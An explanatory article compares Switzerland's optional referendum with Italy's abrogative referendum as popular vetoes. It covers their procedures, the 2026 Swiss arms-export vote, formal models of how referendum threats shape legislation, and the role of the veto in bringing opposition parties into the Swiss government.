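# Swiss optional and Italian abrogative referendums as popular vetoes over legislation

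## How the two referendums work

Switzerland and Italy both give voters a popular veto, which is the power to reject laws passed by parliament but not to write them. In Switzerland, a new law goes to a national vote before it takes effect if 50,000 voters sign a demand within 100 days. This is called the optional referendum because the vote takes place only if somebody demands it. Italian voters can trigger a vote on repealing a law already in force by collecting 500,000 signatures. This is called the abrogative referendum, after the legal term for repealing a statute.

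Both countries also hold other kinds of national vote, and people often do not distinguish between them. The Swiss ballot of 29 November 2026 illustrates the differences, since it carried four questions of three kinds. Two were popular initiatives, in which citizens propose an amendment to the Constitution and gather 100,000 signatures for it within 18 months. The initiative to restrict fireworks passed with 59.8%, and the one on the taxation of married couples failed, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms* (2026). The proposed rise in value-added tax was a mandatory referendum, which 55.2% voted against. It needed no signatures because Swiss VAT rates are set in the Constitution, and every change to the Constitution must go to a vote. Only the question on looser rules for arms exports came from a popular veto, in which opponents had collected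 signatures against a law that parliament had already passed.

Governments and parliaments also sometimes call votes that no standing rule requires. One example, from Eurac Research's *A brief history of referendums in Italy*, is Italy's 1989 consultative vote on giving the European Parliament a mandate to draft a constitution. The people in office choose the subject of such a vote, whereas in a popular veto the opponents of a law choose it and the authorities must hold the vote.

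### The Swiss procedure

The optional referendum dates from the revised Constitution of 1874. The Schweizer Parlament's *Die ersten 7 fakultativen Referenden auf Bundesebene* records that voters rejected five of the first seven laws challenged, between 1875 and 1877. A challenge required 30,000 signatures until 1977 and has required 50,000 since. Women gained the federal vote in 1971, which roughly doubled the electorate, so 50,000 signatures in 1977 represented a smaller share of voters than 30,000 had before 1971. Today, 50,000 is a little under 1% of the electorate.

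Signature collection can begin once the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office, publishes a law in the official gazette. Any voter, including one who lives abroad, can start collecting signatures against the law without forming a committee. Several groups can collect against the same law for opposite reasons, and their signatures count together, according to ch.ch's *How is a referendum launched?*. Signers write their names by hand on a sheet for their own commune (municipality), and the commune checks that they are entitled to vote, as described in the Federal Chancellery's *Bescheinigung von Unterschriften ohne eigenhändigen Eintrag von Name und Vornamen*.

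Any eight of the 26 cantons, the country's member states, can also demand a vote together. A canton's parliament decides whether to join the demand unless the canton's own rules give that decision to someone else, according to the Swiss parliament's reference sheet, *Faktenblatt Referendum* (Parlamentsdienste, 2024).

If too few voters and too few cantons request a referendum by the deadline, the law goes ahead. If enough of either do, the whole electorate votes on whether to accept it. A simple majority of those voting decides. There is no minimum turnout, and the law does not need a majority of the cantons, as a constitutional amendment does. If voters reject the law, the existing rules stay. A law cannot take effect until the deadline passes without a valid request or voters accept it. The exception is urgent federal laws, which take effect at once and face a referendum afterwards or none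 at all.

The veto covers federal acts, certain other parliamentary decisions and the more important treaties. It does not cover the budget or ordinances, which are the detailed rules the government issues under a law. Under the Constitution, important rules belong in a federal act, where voters can veto them, but according to the Parlamentsdienste, the Constitution does not completely define "important". Parliament decides which rules are important, and so partly decides how far the veto extends.

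### The War Materiel Act, 2025 to 2026

The arms-export question of November 2026 went through all these stages. Swiss law had banned exports of war materiel to countries at war, and buyers had to promise not to pass Swiss weapons on. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Switzerland blocked other European states from giving Ukraine ammunition and armoured vehicles they had bought from Switzerland. *Schweizer stimmen für Lockerung der Waffenexporte* (Hirt, Revill and Farge, 2026) reports that Germany responded by shutting Swiss firms out of arms contracts, and that Denmark and the Netherlands cancelled orders.

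The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, sent parliament a draft amendment on 12 February 2025. The Council of States, the chamber of the cantons, considered it on 11 June. The Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2025) includes a motion to reject the bill outright from eight members of the security committee in the National Council, the larger chamber. The motion failed. Both chambers passed the amendment on 19 December 2025, by 122 votes to 68 in the National Council and 31 to 11 in the Council of States, according to Keystone-SDA's *Allianz sammelt Unterschriften gegen gelockerte Waffenexportregeln*. The amendment allowed exports to a list of mostly Western countries even when they are at war, and no longer automatically required a promise not to re-export. Exports to Ukraine remained barred because of the law of neutrality.

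The Chancellery published the text on 7 January 2026, and the deadline for signatures was 17 April, exactly 100 days later (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial*, 2026, last page). An alliance of the Social Democrats, the Greens, the small Protestant party EVP, peace groups and aid organisations began collecting in January. The Group for a Switzerland without an Army ran the operation, and according to Watson's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial*, it and the Social Democrats collected well over half of the signatures. With a month to go, the alliance had 62,000 signatures. The Chancellery also provided a second signature sheet against the same law, in the name of an individual (Bundeskanzlei forms).

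The alliance submitted its signature sheets on Friday 17 April, the last possible day, and reported more than 75,000 signatures, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on exporting war materiel*. The Federal Chancellery's ruling of 29 April, *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes* (Bundeskanzlei, 2026), recorded only 58,952 signatures submitted, of which 58,767 were valid. Urech (2026), in *Gemeinden geschont*, found similar gaps in two other referendums that year and attributed them partly to thousands of signatures being left uncertified to spare the communes work. Something similar probably happened here, though the ruling gives no reason. Zurich and Bern together supplied 44% of the valid signatures, which is allowed because the law does not require any geographical spread.

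While the alliance was collecting signatures, the list of favoured countries had 25 names. On 27 May, after the signatures were in, the government extended the list to every member of the EU and the European Free Trade Association, as the Federal Council announced in *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026), and by November it had 36. The list is an annex to a government ordinance, which voters cannot challenge. They were therefore voting on an amendment whose reach the government had already widened and could widen again.

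On 29 November, 54.3% voted Yes. taz's *Referendum mit Abstand gewonnen* reports turnout of about 48%, with almost 1.5 million votes in favour and a little over 1.2 million against. The Yes side had budgeted about three million francs for the campaign and the No side 580,000. Five cantons voted No, Basel-Stadt most clearly, but the cantonal results had no legal effect.

The opponents had done better five years earlier, when they backed a popular initiative to tighten export rules and parliament, under pressure from it, gave up most of a planned relaxation, according to cash.ch's *Stimmvolk sagt Ja zu neuen Waffenexportregeln*. In 2026 they got no change to the law, but the referendum delayed the amendment by at least seven months, since the government could otherwise have brought it into force soon after 17 April. The government expected to settle the details only in the first half of 2027,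 according to cash.ch's *Stimmbevölkerung öffnet Türen für gelockerte Waffenexporte*.

### The Italian procedure

Article 75 of the Italian Constitution, in force since 1948, lets 500,000 voters or five regional councils demand a vote on repealing all or part of a law. The article left the procedure to a later statute, which Parliament did not pass until 1970 (Law 352), so nobody could demand such a vote for the first 22 years.

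Promoters write a question naming the law, or particular words and clauses within it, that they want to remove. They cannot propose replacement wording. They have three months to collect the signatures and must file them by 30 September. Law 352 also bars filing in the last year of a parliament's term and for some months around an election.

Two courts then examine the request. An office of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, checks the signatures and whether the request meets the legal requirements. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question may go to voters, a step called the admissibility review. Article 75 excludes tax and budget laws, amnesties and pardons, and laws ratifying treaties, and the Court has added criteria of its own. Switzerland has no admissibility review for optional referendums, perhaps because voters decide on the text that parliament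 passed and the challengers have no say in its wording.

If both courts approve a question, it goes to a vote between 15 April and 15 June. Voters decide whether to repeal the law, so here a Yes vote is a vote against it. Repeal requires a majority of valid votes and, under the clause reproduced in International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*, the participation of a majority of all eligible voters. If this turnout quorum is not met, the law stays, however large the majority for Yes. If Yes wins and the quorum is met, the President of the Republic declares the repeal by decree. The decree can postpone the effect by up to 60 days, which gives parliament a little time to deal with the gap left by the repeal. If No wins, the same question cannot be put to voters again for five years.

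Italians first used the procedure in May 1974, after Catholic groups gathered signatures to repeal the December 1970 law that had introduced divorce. Almost 88% of voters took part, and about 59% voted against repeal, so the law remained in force. Eurac Research counts 77 abrogative referendums up to early 2026.

Italy's constitutional referendum is easy to confuse with the abrogative one because 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand either. A fifth of the members of either chamber can also demand a constitutional referendum. It applies to constitutional amendments that parliament has approved by less than a two-thirds majority. It takes place before the amendment enters into force and has no quorum, so in these respects it is closer to the Swiss optional referendum than to the abrogative one.

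### Stopping a law and removing one

| | Swiss optional referendum | Italian abrogative referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Laws open to attack | New federal acts, certain other decisions of parliament, important treaties | Laws in force, whole or in part, except on taxes, the budget, amnesties, pardons and treaties |
| When | Within 100 days of publication | Years later if need be, within the yearly filing period |
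| Who can demand it | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | 500,000 voters or five regional councils |
| A Yes majority | The law can take effect | The law, or the part named, goes, if turnout reaches the quorum |
| A No majority | The law fails and the old rules stay | The law stays |
| If nobody acts | The law takes effect | The law stays in force and open to later challenge |

Both referendums require signatures from roughly 1% of the electorate, which in Italy means 500,000 of about 51 million eligible voters. The turnout rules differ much more. Turnout in the Swiss arms-export vote was 48%, and a No majority would have blocked the amendment. In Italy, a Yes majority at that turnout would have repealed nothing, and about half of the country's abrogative referendums have failed because turnout was too low.

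The difference in timing matters at least as much. *Referendums in Europe*, a 2005 report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes Swiss referendums as generally "suspensive", meaning that they hold a law back until voters have decided. It classes Italy's votes on ordinary legislation as abrogative, meaning that they can repeal a law already in force. The Commission thought that this difference helps Swiss challengers. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes its reasoning that voters are always readier to oppose a law that is not yet in force than one they have seen applied. "Always" is too strong, since people can also turn against a law once they see what it does, but the general point seems right because the people who benefit from a law in force know who they are.

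When Italians voted on the divorce law in May 1974, they had been able to divorce for more than three years, so a Yes to repeal would have taken away a right that people were already using. The new Swiss arms export rules had not yet taken effect when the country voted on them, and a No would have left manufacturers in the same position as before. When voters reject a Swiss law, the old rules still apply, whereas an Italian repeal can leave a gap in the law. Delay also has opposite effects, because the Swiss law is on hold during the campaign while the Italian law stays in force.

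Italian voters do have the advantage that their right to call a referendum does not expire. Swiss voters cannot call a vote to repeal an ordinary federal act once the 100 days have passed. They can then only launch a popular initiative to amend the Constitution, which requires twice as many signatures and a majority of both voters and cantons. Most Swiss laws go unchallenged. According to Swissinfo, around 6% faced an optional referendum over the twentieth century.

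## How the threat of a referendum changes a bill

Few Swiss laws go to a popular vote, so much of the veto's effect probably comes earlier, when officials and legislators change a bill because someone might demand a vote on it. This is called anticipatory influence. For example, a government may drop a clause that trade unions dislike so that they have no reason to collect signatures against the bill. Similarly, Italian parliaments have sometimes amended laws already in force to avoid a referendum on repealing them.

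### A worked example

Suppose every version of a policy sits on a scale from 0 to 100. The current law is at 30. The middle voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other, wants 45, and parliament wants 80. Everyone prefers the option closer to what they want.

The current law is at 30, 15 points below the middle voter's preferred 45, so she will accept a new law up to 15 points above 45, which is 60. If parliament passed 61, she and everyone who wants less than she does would prefer the old law, and a majority would vote No. Parliament therefore passes 60, where she is indifferent and the example assumes that she votes Yes. The opponents do not collect signatures, because they would lose, so no vote takes place and the threat's effect does not appear in the voting statistics. Without the veto, parliament would have passed 80, so the threat has moved the law by 20 points.

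The reasoning comes from *Why is Swiss Politics so Stable?* (Moser 1996), a formal model of Swiss law-making. If Q is the current law and P is the law the middle voter prefers, the highest bill she will accept is 2P − Q, which is 90 − 30 = 60 in the example.

The middle voter would choose 45, so the new law at 60 is no better for her than the old one at 30, though it is far better than 80 would be. Parliament writes the bill, so it can choose the version it likes best among all those she would accept.

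The limit also depends on how much voters dislike the current law. If that law stood at 10, the middle voter would accept anything up to 80, so parliament could pass exactly what it wanted. Moser points out that expiry dates can weaken the veto in this way, because rejecting the replacement for an expired law may leave voters with no rules.

If parliament wanted 35, it could pass it, because voters who wanted 45 would still prefer 35 to the existing 30 and could not use the referendum to ask for more. The threat of a vote therefore shrinks or prevents some changes but never enlarges one, which gives the existing law an advantage even if voters have no particular attachment to it.

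A Swiss law also needs the approval of both chambers, and the threat of a referendum affects the bargain between them. Suppose the Council of States wants 50 and the National Council wants 80. The Council of States would accept anything up to 70, because 70 is as far from 50 as the current law is. Moser assumes that two equally strong chambers settle halfway between what the more cautious one wants and the highest bill that can pass. Without a referendum, they would settle at 60, halfway between 50 and 70. If voters would reject anything above 60, the chambers settle at 55 instead. The threat therefore changes the bill even though voters would have accepted 60.

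### Signature costs and uncertainty about voters

The model so far assumes that opponents can force a vote at no cost and that parliament knows exactly what voters want. Moser drops both assumptions in an extension, and his results carry over to the same scale.

Suppose first that parliament still knows that the middle voter wants 45, but that collecting signatures costs the opponents, who like the current law, as much as a 40-point change in policy. They would win a vote against a bill at 70, but winning would save them only 40 points, so they leave the bill alone. Parliament can therefore pass 70, ten points above the highest bill voters would accept. If the campaign cost 20 points, the limit would stay at 60, because any higher bill would still be worth challenging. If it cost 50 points or more, parliament could pass 80 and the veto would have no effect.

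Now suppose parliament knows only that the middle voter wants something between 30 and 60, with every value equally likely. The opponents know her wish exactly and force a vote only if they will win. Parliament must choose between a bold bill that may fail and a cautious one that nobody will challenge. Its best choice depends on what a challenge costs:

| Cost of a challenge, in points | Bill that parliament passes | What the opponents do | Average result |
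|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 | 60 | Challenge and defeat it half the time | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | Nothing | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | Nothing | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | Nothing | 70 |
| 50 or more | 80 | Nothing | 80 |

When the cost of a challenge rises from 10 points to 20, parliament moderates its bill from 60 to 50 and the votes stop. The average result still moves closer to what parliament wants, from 45 to 50, because opponents would no longer gain enough from challenging a bill at 50 to justify the cost. A more moderate bill and fewer votes therefore don't show that parliament is paying more attention to voters.

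Referendum defeats are also weak evidence that parliament is out of touch with voters. If parliament wanted 45, the midpoint of what voters might want, and challenges were easy to mount, it would pass 45 and still lose a quarter of the time.

Economists disagree about whether the veto gives organised groups too much power. Moser discusses a 1994 model by Ursprung in which voters know little about a bill's consequences and interest groups can sway them with propaganda, so voters may reject a law they would have wanted if they had understood it. In Moser's own model, opponents win only when the middle voter prefers the old law, so a well-informed group that can easily collect signatures helps voters. Moser objects that Ursprung's voters keep making the same mistake, always in favour of the existing law. But Moser's assumption that opponents always know what voters want is also hard to believe,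 because challengers lose most Swiss referendums.

### Neidhart's thesis and the voting record

The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the optional referendum had turned Swiss law-making into negotiation. In his account, the authorities bargain in advance with any organisation strong enough to force a vote, and the referendum matters more as a threat than as a decision by voters.

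Later scholars have largely adopted this view. Kübler (2024) writes in *Citizen participation through direct legislation* that when a draft meets strong opposition from such organisations, the government often "sands down the edges" before sending it to parliament. It learns of their objections through the consultation procedure. In parliament, the parties seek a large majority rather than the smallest one that would pass the bill, because they have learned that laws with narrow support tend to fail at the ballot box. They also have much to lose if a law is defeated. Swissinfo describes a No vote that wiped out seven years of parliamentary work.

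Voters rejected many laws before these habits took hold. According to Giovanoli's *Die eidgenössischen Volksabstimmungen 1874—1931*, opponents forced votes on 40 laws between 1874 and 1931, and voters rejected 26 of them. Some of these laws were minor. In 1884 voters refused the justice department a trained lawyer, at a salary of 5,500 to 7,000 francs, and refused the Swiss legation in Washington 10,000 francs a year for office costs. Giovanoli thought opponents attacked such measures because the public was in a mood to reject anything, which let them teach the government a lesson.

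By Kübler's figures, the Swiss government won 30% of optional referendums up to 1900, 44% from 1901 to 1960 and 68% from 1961 to 2020. Over the same years, the governing coalition took in one opposition party after another, which gave the parties most able to force a vote a share in writing the laws.

Official counts from the Parlamentsdienste cover the last four completed legislatures, the four-year terms of parliament:

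| Legislature | Acts open to an optional referendum | Went to a vote | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48th (2007–2011) | 241 | 7 | 3 |
| 49th (2011–2015) | 247 | 12 | 2 |
| 50th (2015–2019) | 204 | 12 | 5 |
| 51st (2019–2023) | 244 | 21 | 8 |

Of 936 acts, 52 (5.6%) went to a vote and 18 (1.9%) failed. Voters rejected about a third of the laws that opponents challenged, compared with almost two thirds between 1874 and 1931.

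The small number of challenges fits Neidhart's thesis, since the authorities may have already met the objections, but it may also have causes that don't involve anticipatory influence. Perhaps nobody objected. The acts open to challenge include boundary changes between cantons, for example, which probably interest few people elsewhere. Or opponents may have objected but been unable to afford a signature drive.

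The falling rate of rejection is just as ambiguous. Bills may have become more acceptable, or challengers may have become more willing to force votes they expect to lose. The second possibility deserves some weight, because challenges have become more frequent. Opponents forced 40 votes in the 57 years that Giovanoli covers and 52 in the 16 years of the official table. The share of acts that went to a vote also rose in each of the four legislatures, from 2.9% to 8.6%. The pandemic explains some of the last increase, but the rise began earlier. Negotiation may therefore have become less effective at satisfying those who could force a vote.

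### Tests on federal bills

Researchers cannot observe the bill that parliament would have passed if nobody could force a referendum, so they cannot test the threat's effect directly and look for indirect signs instead.

In the conference paper *When the Dog Walks the Owner?*, Leemann (2011) examined 426 federal bills and proposals, using National Council votes from 1996 to 2005. He placed each bill on an economic and a cultural dimension, according to which of the five largest parties voted for it, and measured its distance from the chamber's average position. He then estimated three decisions together: whether parliament passed the bill, whether opponents forced a vote and whether voters accepted it. Estimating them separately would have been misleading, because legislators who expect voters to reject a bill may never pass it.

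In his basic model, bills further from the centre were less likely to pass parliament. Those that passed were more likely to face a challenge, and voters were more likely to reject them. The most extreme bills rarely reached a popular vote because most failed in parliament.

Anticipatory influence would produce this pattern, but a bill far from the centre would struggle to find a majority in parliament even without the referendum. The results for voters also rest on only 33 popular votes. When Leemann took account of which parties opposed a bill, its distance from the centre was no longer a statistically significant predictor of challenges or rejections. Strong opposition from the Greens or the right-wing Swiss People's Party did predict challenges. Leemann warned that the result depended on how he set up the model, and he did not conclude that a bill's position was irrelevant.

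He had also expected fewer challenges to government bills, which are more carefully prepared, but he found no clear difference. This is weaker evidence against Neidhart than it may appear, because the comparison was between bills at the same distance from the centre. If the government protects its bills by moving them towards the centre, such a comparison leaves out the main effect of negotiation.

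Leemann mainly studied whether parties force referendums to help themselves in elections. A party has most to gain when it is united against a law that divides its rivals and matters to voters. For the Swiss People's Party, immigration and relations with the EU are such subjects. He found no systematic evidence that parties abuse the referendum this way, but the possibility matters for Neidhart's thesis. Parliament can win over an opponent who dislikes a clause by changing it, but a party that wants a campaign may refuse any offer.

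Occasionally a first attempt fails and the negotiation becomes visible. In February 2017 voters clearly rejected a corporate tax reform that the Social Democrats had fought. The following year parliament passed a new tax reform combined with funding for the state pension. Several committees from the left and the right, many of them made up of the parties' youth wings, forced a vote on the package (Bühlmann 2024, *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)*). Voters accepted it in May 2019. Parliament had evidently offered the left something to get its tax reform through, but only after a defeat, so the case cannot show how much it would have offered in response to a threat alone.

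### Comparisons between cantons

Researchers can also compare cantons, because their referendum rules differ. Many cantons must hold a vote before spending money on a new programme. Feld and Matsusaka, in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, estimated that these mandatory votes reduced spending by 19% in the median canton between 1980 and 1998. *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?*, a working paper covering 1890 to 2000, put the reduction at 9%. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because the working paper controlled for lasting differences between cantons. A canton whose voters dislike public spending may both require budget votes and spend little, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole difference to the votes.

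These studies examine automatic rather than optional votes, and the votes are on budgets, which the federal optional referendum does not cover. They do not measure how much an optional veto restrains a parliament compared with no veto, which is the comparison required to test Neidhart's thesis. Spending totals also do not separate projects that voters rejected from projects that governments never proposed for fear of rejection, and only the latter reflect anticipatory influence.

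Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) studied whether cantonal policy matches what the canton's voters want. According to a literature review by Şimşek, Limão and colleagues (2025), in *Recent insights on direct democracy*, they found that direct democracy brings policy closer to public opinion mainly where the people and the political elite want different things. They used this variation to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether direct democracy makes any difference. The worked example leads to the same expectation, since a veto changes nothing when parliament already wants what voters will accept. However, their work covers popular initiatives as well as referendums, so the veto may account for only part of the effect.

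*The initiative, referendum, and distribution of income*, a study of Swiss cantons, found that easier access to the initiative lowered top incomes and raised those of the upper middle class. Governments had changed their policies in response to what voters might propose. The study found no such effect for the popular referendum. The threat of a veto therefore does not seem to have led governments to change policies that affect incomes, though it may well influence other policies.

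### Who can afford to force a vote

If the authorities bargain with whoever can force a vote, then how hard it is to collect signatures determines whom they bargain with. In 1880 the required signatures equalled almost 5% of voters, a far larger share than today, but strong opponents had no difficulty collecting them even then. In 1882 Catholic conservatives and defenders of the cantons' powers gathered 181,000 signatures, from more than a quarter of the electorate, against the appointment of a federal schools secretary. In 1924 the Social Democrats and trade unions collected over 200,000 against a law that would in practice have ended the eight-hour day. Both campaigns won the votes that followed. Giovanoli notes that organisers aimed for far more signatures than they needed to start the campaign with an advantage.

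Smaller groups often fail to collect the 50,000 signatures required for a referendum. In 2012 opponents of tax agreements with Germany, Austria and Britain collected between 46,848 and 48,604 against each. The next year, another committee abandoned its drive against higher subsidies for renewable energy because it ran out of money. Three drives failed in 2016, including one against a law on surveillance of post and telecommunications, although the youth wings of all the parties backed the drive. In Bühlmann's yearly reviews, the drives that succeeded usually had the support of a party, a trade union, a business association or an established campaign group.

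Backing of this kind helps but does not guarantee success. In 2020 members of parliament from the Swiss People's Party failed to collect enough signatures against benefits for older unemployed people. Cantons find it even harder to force a vote. Valais tried to do so on a tax agreement with the United States, but no other canton joined it. In 2015 only four cantons, of the eight required, opposed a decision on payments between richer and poorer cantons.

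The rules for collecting signatures matter as well as the number required. Communes must normally certify signatures within the 100-day collection period, which leaves less time for collecting them. During the pandemic, the government let committees submit uncertified signatures so that they could collect until the last day. Opponents of one revision of the Covid-19 law submitted 187,239 signatures. All eight signature drives against acts that parliament passed in 2021 succeeded, covering about 12% of the acts open to challenge, compared with 3% to 5% from 2015 to 2017. Public anger over pandemic policy must explain part of the increase, but several of the drives concerned unrelated subjects such as media subsidies and taxes on capital.

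Raising the number of signatures required would make little difference to large organisations. Giovanoli made this point about popular initiatives. He thought that most of the organisations behind them could easily have collected tens of thousands more signatures, and that only a few outsiders would have dropped out. In Moser's model, parliament can move further from what voters want when a referendum is harder to launch.

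Committees that lack volunteers can pay commercial firms to collect signatures. In September 2024 Swiss newspapers reported that some of these firms were suspected of forging signatures, mostly for popular initiatives, and the Federal Chancellery had already filed criminal complaints. The affair strengthened calls for electronic collection, and the government began to prepare limited trials. Electronic signing could make forgery harder and would save committees much of the expense of street collection.

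Italy has gone further by letting voters sign referendum requests online with a digital identity since 2021. In 2024 the government opened a free public platform for these signatures. That September, a proposal to shorten the residence requirement for citizenship gathered more than 500,000 signatures within a few weeks, most of them online. Online signing makes it much cheaper to request a vote in Italy, but the promoters must still persuade about 25 million people to vote.

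## How referendum threats brought opponents into Swiss government

The two chambers of the Swiss parliament, sitting together, elect the seven members of the Federal Council. From 1848 the Radicals held all seven seats. Today four parties share them, and two of these, the Social Democrats and the Swiss People's Party, hardly ever vote together against the others. The usual explanation is that the optional referendum pushed the Radicals and their successors into co-optation, giving other parties seats in government in exchange for expected restraint in using the veto. The Swiss call the resulting practice of sharing government and negotiating laws "concordance".

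### From one party to four

The Catholic-Conservatives were the first opponents to get a seat in the Federal Council. After 1874 they forced votes on many of the Radicals' most important laws. In 1891 they opposed a decision to buy the Central Railway, a private company. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss national votes, the state would have exchanged the company's 100,000 shares for bonds worth 1,000 francs each, paying 3% a year. Voters rejected the purchase. The same year, the Radicals offered the Catholic-Conservatives one seat, and they accepted.

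*Consensus Democracy* (Linder and Mueller 2021) dates the Catholic party's second seat to 1908 and the first seat of the farmers' party, which had split from the Radicals, to 1928. The more common dates are 1919 and 1929. The difference matters for the Catholic seat because Switzerland also held its first parliamentary election under proportional representation in 1919, in which the Radicals lost their majority.

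The Social Democrats waited longest to join the government. In 1935 they became the largest party in the National Council, with 27% of the seats, but the parties to their right refused to govern with them, and they did not enter the Federal Council until 1943. After a short period without them in government, parliament agreed in 1959 on what became known as the magic formula, which gave two seats each to the Radicals, the Catholic-Conservatives and the Social Democrats, and one to the farmers' party. The farmers' party later became the Swiss People's Party. In 2003, by then the largest party in the National Council, it gained a second seat, taken from the Christian Democrats (formerly the Catholic-Conservatives).

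### The case for co-optation

The argument is that a minority that loses in parliament can still block laws by calling referendums, and these defeats hurt the majority more than giving up a seat in government would. The minority has little hope of ever winning a majority, so it gains more from helping to write laws than from defeating them. Once it has a seat, it calls fewer referendums. According to Swissinfo, the parties share power out of strategic calculation, not any particular love of compromise.

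The Catholic-Conservatives could force a referendum on their own, but they needed allies to win it. They had won only 35 of the 147 seats in the National Council in 1890, according to Wikiwand's *1890 Swiss federal election*. They worked with another conservative group, the Eidgenössischer Verein, against the railway purchase. Social Democrats also collected signatures, and more than a fifth of all signatures came from the mainly Protestant canton of Vaud. Giving the Catholic-Conservatives a seat in government could therefore remove only part of the referendum threat, since the other opponents could still call a vote.

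The Radicals lost little power by giving up a seat in 1891, since they kept the other six and could outvote the newcomer on everything. They may also have wanted a partner for reasons other than referendums. Linder and Mueller write that referendums were making the Radicals' large majority in parliament useless, but the 1890 results gave them 74 of 147 seats in the National Council, a majority of one. They could probably count on some of the smaller groups, but a party with such a narrow majority has reasons to look for allies even without a referendum.

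In the 1930s, by contrast, the governing parties kept the Social Democrats out of government, even though referendum challenges from all sides were blocking legislation and the Social Democrats were strong enough to make trouble. The governing parties evidently thought that having a socialist minister would be worse for them than losing referendums. They also had less need to bring opponents into government because parliament could avoid a referendum by declaring a law urgent.

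The best evidence on whether a party does better inside the government comes from the People's Party, which tried leaving. In 2003 parliament gave the party's second government seat to Christoph Blocher, its informal leader, who continued to act as leader while in office. In late 2007 Social Democrats, Christian Democrats and Greens replaced him with a more moderate member of his own party. The People's Party then expelled both of its serving ministers from its parliamentary group and declared "fundamental opposition" to the government.

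This lasted about a year. When one of the two ministers resigned in late 2008, the party immediately claimed the seat and proposed Blocher again. Most of the other parties still refused him, and parliament elected a former party leader, Ueli Maurer, by 122 votes to 121 over a more moderate member of the party. The party got its second seat back in 2015.

The party clearly thought it was better off in government. But between 1991 and 2007 it had more than doubled its share of the vote while holding a seat in government and campaigning against much of what the government did. It didn't have to choose between governing and opposing, as the argument assumes a minority must. A seat in government also doesn't guarantee influence. In the 1980s the Social Democrats had two ministers, yet the centre-right parties regularly outvoted the left in parliament on public finance, energy and the environment.

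The weakest part of the argument is the claim that including parties in government reduces referendum challenges. The government's success rate in referendums rose as the coalition grew, but that doesn't show that parties in government called fewer of them. Linder and Mueller note that there were few optional referendums in the decades after the Second World War, when a growing economy allowed the government to offer something to everyone. Agreement became harder after the recession of the 1970s, although the same four parties were still in government. Freiburghaus and Mueller (2023), in *Switzerland, Quo Vadis?*, report that the average number of optional referendums rose from one a year to three from the 1990s on, again under the same four parties.

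The People's Party's loss of government seats offers another rough test. The party recognised neither minister as its own for most of 2008, and it had one instead of two from 2009 to 2015. If holding seats restrained the party, challenges should have been more frequent in those years than later. But a smaller share of acts went to a vote in the two legislatures before it recovered its second seat than in the two after. These figures count challenges by everyone, so the party may still have shown some restraint after 2015, but other causes would then have outweighed it.

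### Other reasons for sharing power

Linder and Mueller call direct democracy the most important cause of power-sharing, ahead of federalism and proportional representation. The small Catholic cantons had a strong position from the start. In 1872, before the optional referendum existed, they and French-speaking cantons blocked a new constitution that would have centralised the country, and the Radicals had to compromise to get the 1874 version accepted. The cantons' strength is only partly a rival explanation, because the opponents blocked the 1872 draft in a mandatory referendum, which is also a popular veto.

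Proportional representation is a more serious rival explanation. After 1919 the Radicals needed partners to pass anything in parliament, as the largest party does in many European countries, so the government seats they gave up from then on can be explained without the referendum. However, a party short of a majority usually takes only as many partners as it needs. Until the end of the 1980s the three centre-right parties could generally find a majority without the Social Democrats, who nevertheless held two of the seven seats. The referendum helps explain why they were included, because a law with a safe majority in parliament can still lose a popular vote.

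War and industrial peace probably did more than the referendum to bring the Social Democrats into government. In 1937, at the Federal Council's urging, employers and unions in the engineering industry agreed to negotiate their disputes and give up strikes and lockouts, and other industries followed. The agreement weakened the class conflict that had kept the party out of government, and by 1943 the war had made national unity more urgent. Some scholars describe Switzerland as corporatist, meaning that the state, employers and unions settle economic policy together. On this view, the government's make-up reflects a wider habit of bargaining. Linder and Mueller doubt that the label fits, because Swiss unions were weaker than employers and bargaining varied between industries.

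Mazzoleni and Rayner, who studied the magic formula through records of government elections and newspapers, acknowledge the role of long traditions of compromise but stress the balance of power among the four parties, which the parties kept testing. The change of 2003 fits this account well. The People's Party got its second seat after an election victory, although it had been able to collect the 50,000 signatures for a referendum long before then.

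The referendum therefore explains the 1891 seat best. It also helps to explain why later majorities kept more coalition partners than they needed, but it does little to explain when each of the other parties joined the government.

Comparisons with other places also count against a simple version of the argument. Many American states have referendums without sharing power between parties, while Belgium and the Netherlands share power without regular referendums. But American voters elect their governors directly, so a state legislature could not placate its opponents by offering them a seat in the executive. Comparisons among the Swiss cantons have the same problem. Voters elect the cantonal governments directly, so a canton may have several parties in government because its voters like a balanced ticket, whatever its referendum rules.

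Italy has had a usable popular veto since 1970 but has never developed a permanent all-party government. It has formed broad coalitions in emergencies, such as Mario Draghi's in 2021, but these soon gave way to ordinary party competition. This may be because Italian majorities have less reason to co-opt their opponents. A law stays in force while its opponents campaign to repeal it, and the repeal fails if turnout is too low, so the majority has less to fear from a referendum. Bringing opponents into government is also riskier in Italy, where a government falls if it loses the confidence of parliament, and a partner brought in to prevent referendums could help bring it down. The Swiss parliament cannot remove the Federal Council by a vote of no confidence. Italy is therefore evidence that a popular veto doesn't produce shared government by itself, but it is weak evidence of what the stronger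 Swiss veto did under different institutions.

### Governing parties that fight the government's laws

Because Switzerland has no confidence vote, governing parties can also challenge a law without leaving the government. The Social Democrats had two ministers when they collected signatures against the arms-export law in 2026. According to Linder and Mueller, this usually happens when one governing party, or occasionally two, opposes a bill in parliament and a narrow majority refuses to give way, accepting the risk of a vote. Sometimes a party's cantonal branch calls a referendum against a law that the national party supports. A small outside group can also start a campaign that governing parties then join because they never much liked the compromise.

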